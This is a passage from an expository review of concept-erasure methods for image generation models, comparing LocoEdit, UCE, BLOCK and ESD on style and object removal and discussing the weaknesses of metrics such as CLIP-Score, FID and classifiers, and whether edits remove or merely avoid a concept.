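The most recent comparison of LocoEdit with UCE comes from *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. It also introduces BLOCK, which replaces one small component between the text encoder and the image network with a trained substitute, and switches off the substitute's features for the unwanted concept. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the classifier failed to find the target style, and the second is how often it still recognized the objects:

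| Model | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% / 94.3% | 41.5% / 84.6% | 61.8% / 83.5% | 69.6% / 92.6% |
| FLUX | 68.2% / 95.3% | 66.5% / 83.4% | 67.4% / 76.6% | 88.6% / 96.4% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% / 95.6% | 81.3% / 62.5% | 68.6% / 74.3% | 86.8% / 90.3% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% / 96.4% | 80.1% / 63.5% | 76.8% / 68.7% | 85.4% / 95.5% |

Editing fewer layers did not reliably reduce the damage. In FLUX, where neither edit removed any style, LocoEdit harmed the objects less than UCE did. In both Infinity models, LocoEdit removed more of the style than UCE but also harmed the objects more. Damage seems to depend at least as much on how strongly an edit changes the model as on how many layers it changes.

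LocoEdit does better against UCE when the target is an object. In Infinity-8B, the classifier did not detect the erased object in 88.7% of LocoEdit's images and 75.4% of UCE's, while recognition of other objects was about the same (70.5% and 69.4%). Results were similar in Infinity-2B. LocoEdit's original layer search should work in only these two of the models compared, so the results are some evidence for localized editing.

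BLOCK removed the most style and did the least damage in all four models. It edits a single place determined by the architecture, so it doesn't require a search for Van Gogh. Its results show that a narrow edit can do little damage, but they don't show that the edit has to be where a localization method finds the concept.

A comparison of two versions of ESD also suggests that narrowing an edit does little by itself to preserve unrelated concepts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains the U-Net more broadly. Classifiers recognized unrelated concepts in 71.3% of pictures after ESD-x and 70.4% after ESD-u. UCE, which edits every cross-attention layer, preserved unrelated concepts best in that study, at 75.0%.

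### What each measure misses

CLIP-Score can stay high after a successful removal. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three styles, including Van Gogh's. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, had the worst CLIP-Score for the erased concept (24.3, where lower is better), but the classifiers found the concept in only 0.6% of its pictures, the second-best result. Gradient ascent often produces a similar concept instead, and a picture of something similar can still have a fairly high CLIP-Score for the erased concept.

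CSD, the style measure that Zarei and colleagues used, avoids some of these problems. But a blurred image would also score low on similarity to Van Gogh's style, so a low CSD score does not show that the house is still there or that the picture is any good.

Classifiers can fail on pictures from a model they were not trained on. Zhang and colleagues report that a style classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, was right for 85.4% of its test paintings but only 56.7% of pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their own classifier reached 98% on pictures from their fine-tuned model, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* found that it recognized only 2–6% of styles in pictures from newer models. Because style removal is scored by how often the classifier fails to recognize the style, an unedited FLUX would score 98% on that classifier.

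A classifier with a fixed list of labels also has to assign one to a ruined picture. After ESD erased objects in UnlearnCanvas, the classifier labeled most of the pictures "sea" or "trees" because they contained vague shapes resembling waves and foliage. ESD therefore appeared unusually bad at removing "sea".

Vision-language models that answer questions about a picture are more flexible, and they work well for objects. Saha and colleagues compared CLIP with three such models, and for each editing method their average accuracies were within about three points of one another. Style is harder to identify, and in a test by Moon and colleagues, one model identified 82.5% of styles correctly and another 76.1%. The more accurate model later found the erased style in only 3.8% of pictures edited with Receler, a method that adds small trained modules. It must seldom report a style that is absent,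 so many of its errors are probably missed styles.

FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features that an image network extracts from real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Researchers usually compute FID with captions of everyday photographs, which seldom mention painters, so an edit could turn every Monet into a photograph without changing FID much. This is why TIME's FID could improve while its specificity fell by 22 points. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark reports a similar result for a method called MACE. After MACE removed styles, the model's FID was slightly better than the unedited model's (13.09 against 13.20), but the share of nearby concepts it could still draw had fallen from 69.8% to 46.9%.

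Human raters can notice all of these failures, but they usually see few pictures, and the result depends on which pictures they see. Two people judged 100 pictures to check the classifier used to compare LocoEdit, UCE and BLOCK. Both saw the intended style in 89 of them, and the classifier recognized it in 84 of those. However, the same classifier finds the intended style in only 32–63% of the unedited models' pictures, so the 100 must have been unusually clear examples. The check also doesn't measure how often the classifier reports a style that is absent.

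### How the measure can change the location

These weaknesses affect localization as well as editing, because a search such as LocoGen's uses a score to choose the layers. Suppose an experimenter withholds Van Gogh's name from two layers at a time and gets these invented results:

| Layers without the name | CLIP-Score with the full prompt | Similarity to Van Gogh's style | Pictures with a house | What the pictures show |
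|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.80 | 98% | A house in Van Gogh's style |
| 3 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 4% | A grey blur |
| 6 and 7 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 9% | Van Gogh's brushwork but no house |
| 8 and 9 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 96% | A plainly painted house |

CLIP-Score and style similarity are both lowest at layers 3 and 4, where the swap ruins the picture, so either metric alone leads to the wrong answer. If the experimenter discards the blurred pictures, CLIP-Score is lowest at layers 6 and 7, which control the house, while style similarity is lowest at layers 8 and 9, the correct answer. The experimenter can skip that step by considering only windows where at least 90% of pictures contain a house, then choosing the one with the lowest style similarity.

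Real measures don't always disagree this much. In PixArt-α, CLIP-Score and CSD gave almost the same estimate of how close the ranking of blocks came to the best window. But LocoGen chose its style layers with CLIP-Score alone, and raters found its style changes the least convincing, so its search would be worth repeating with a style measure and an object check.

### Removed or only avoided

If the edited model paints a plain house for "Van Gogh", it may have lost the ability to paint like him, or it may only have stopped responding to his name. Lu and colleagues call these two possibilities destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. To tell them apart, they ran several tests for knowledge that remained in edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the results of the test that generally found the most:

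| Method | Concept found when the prompt names it | Concept found in the test for remaining knowledge | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when the prompt names it, but most of the concept's appearance evidently survives UCE and ESD-x. The methods that leave the fewest traces of the concept also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues did not test LocoEdit, but UCE changes the same kind of matrix in more layers, so LocoEdit, like UCE, probably works by avoidance, steering the model away from the concept rather than removing it.

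The pictures a model draws in place of the concept are another clue to how an edit works. Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened each edit and tracked the pictures with CLIP's image encoder. Gradient ascent and Task Vector, which subtracts a weight change that strengthened the concept, tended to settle on one alternative close to the original. The two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, like those the model makes without a prompt. This test is less conclusive than the others because an avoidance method can also settle on one alternative.

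The distinction between removal and avoidance isn't always clear. Task Vector left few traces in the test shown in the table but considerably more in another. Some concepts that seemed gone in the strongest test reappeared in a weaker one. The studies reviewed in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that erased concepts can often be recovered.

It is also unclear how removing Van Gogh's style should ideally affect the styles of similar painters. Lu and colleagues ask whether it should also remove Edvard Munch's, but don't settle the question. EraseBench counts any loss of a similar painter's style as damage. But if the goal is to stop the model from producing anything that looks like a Van Gogh, a surviving Munch style could count as incomplete removal, and images that preserve it would score worse than under EraseBench's criterion.
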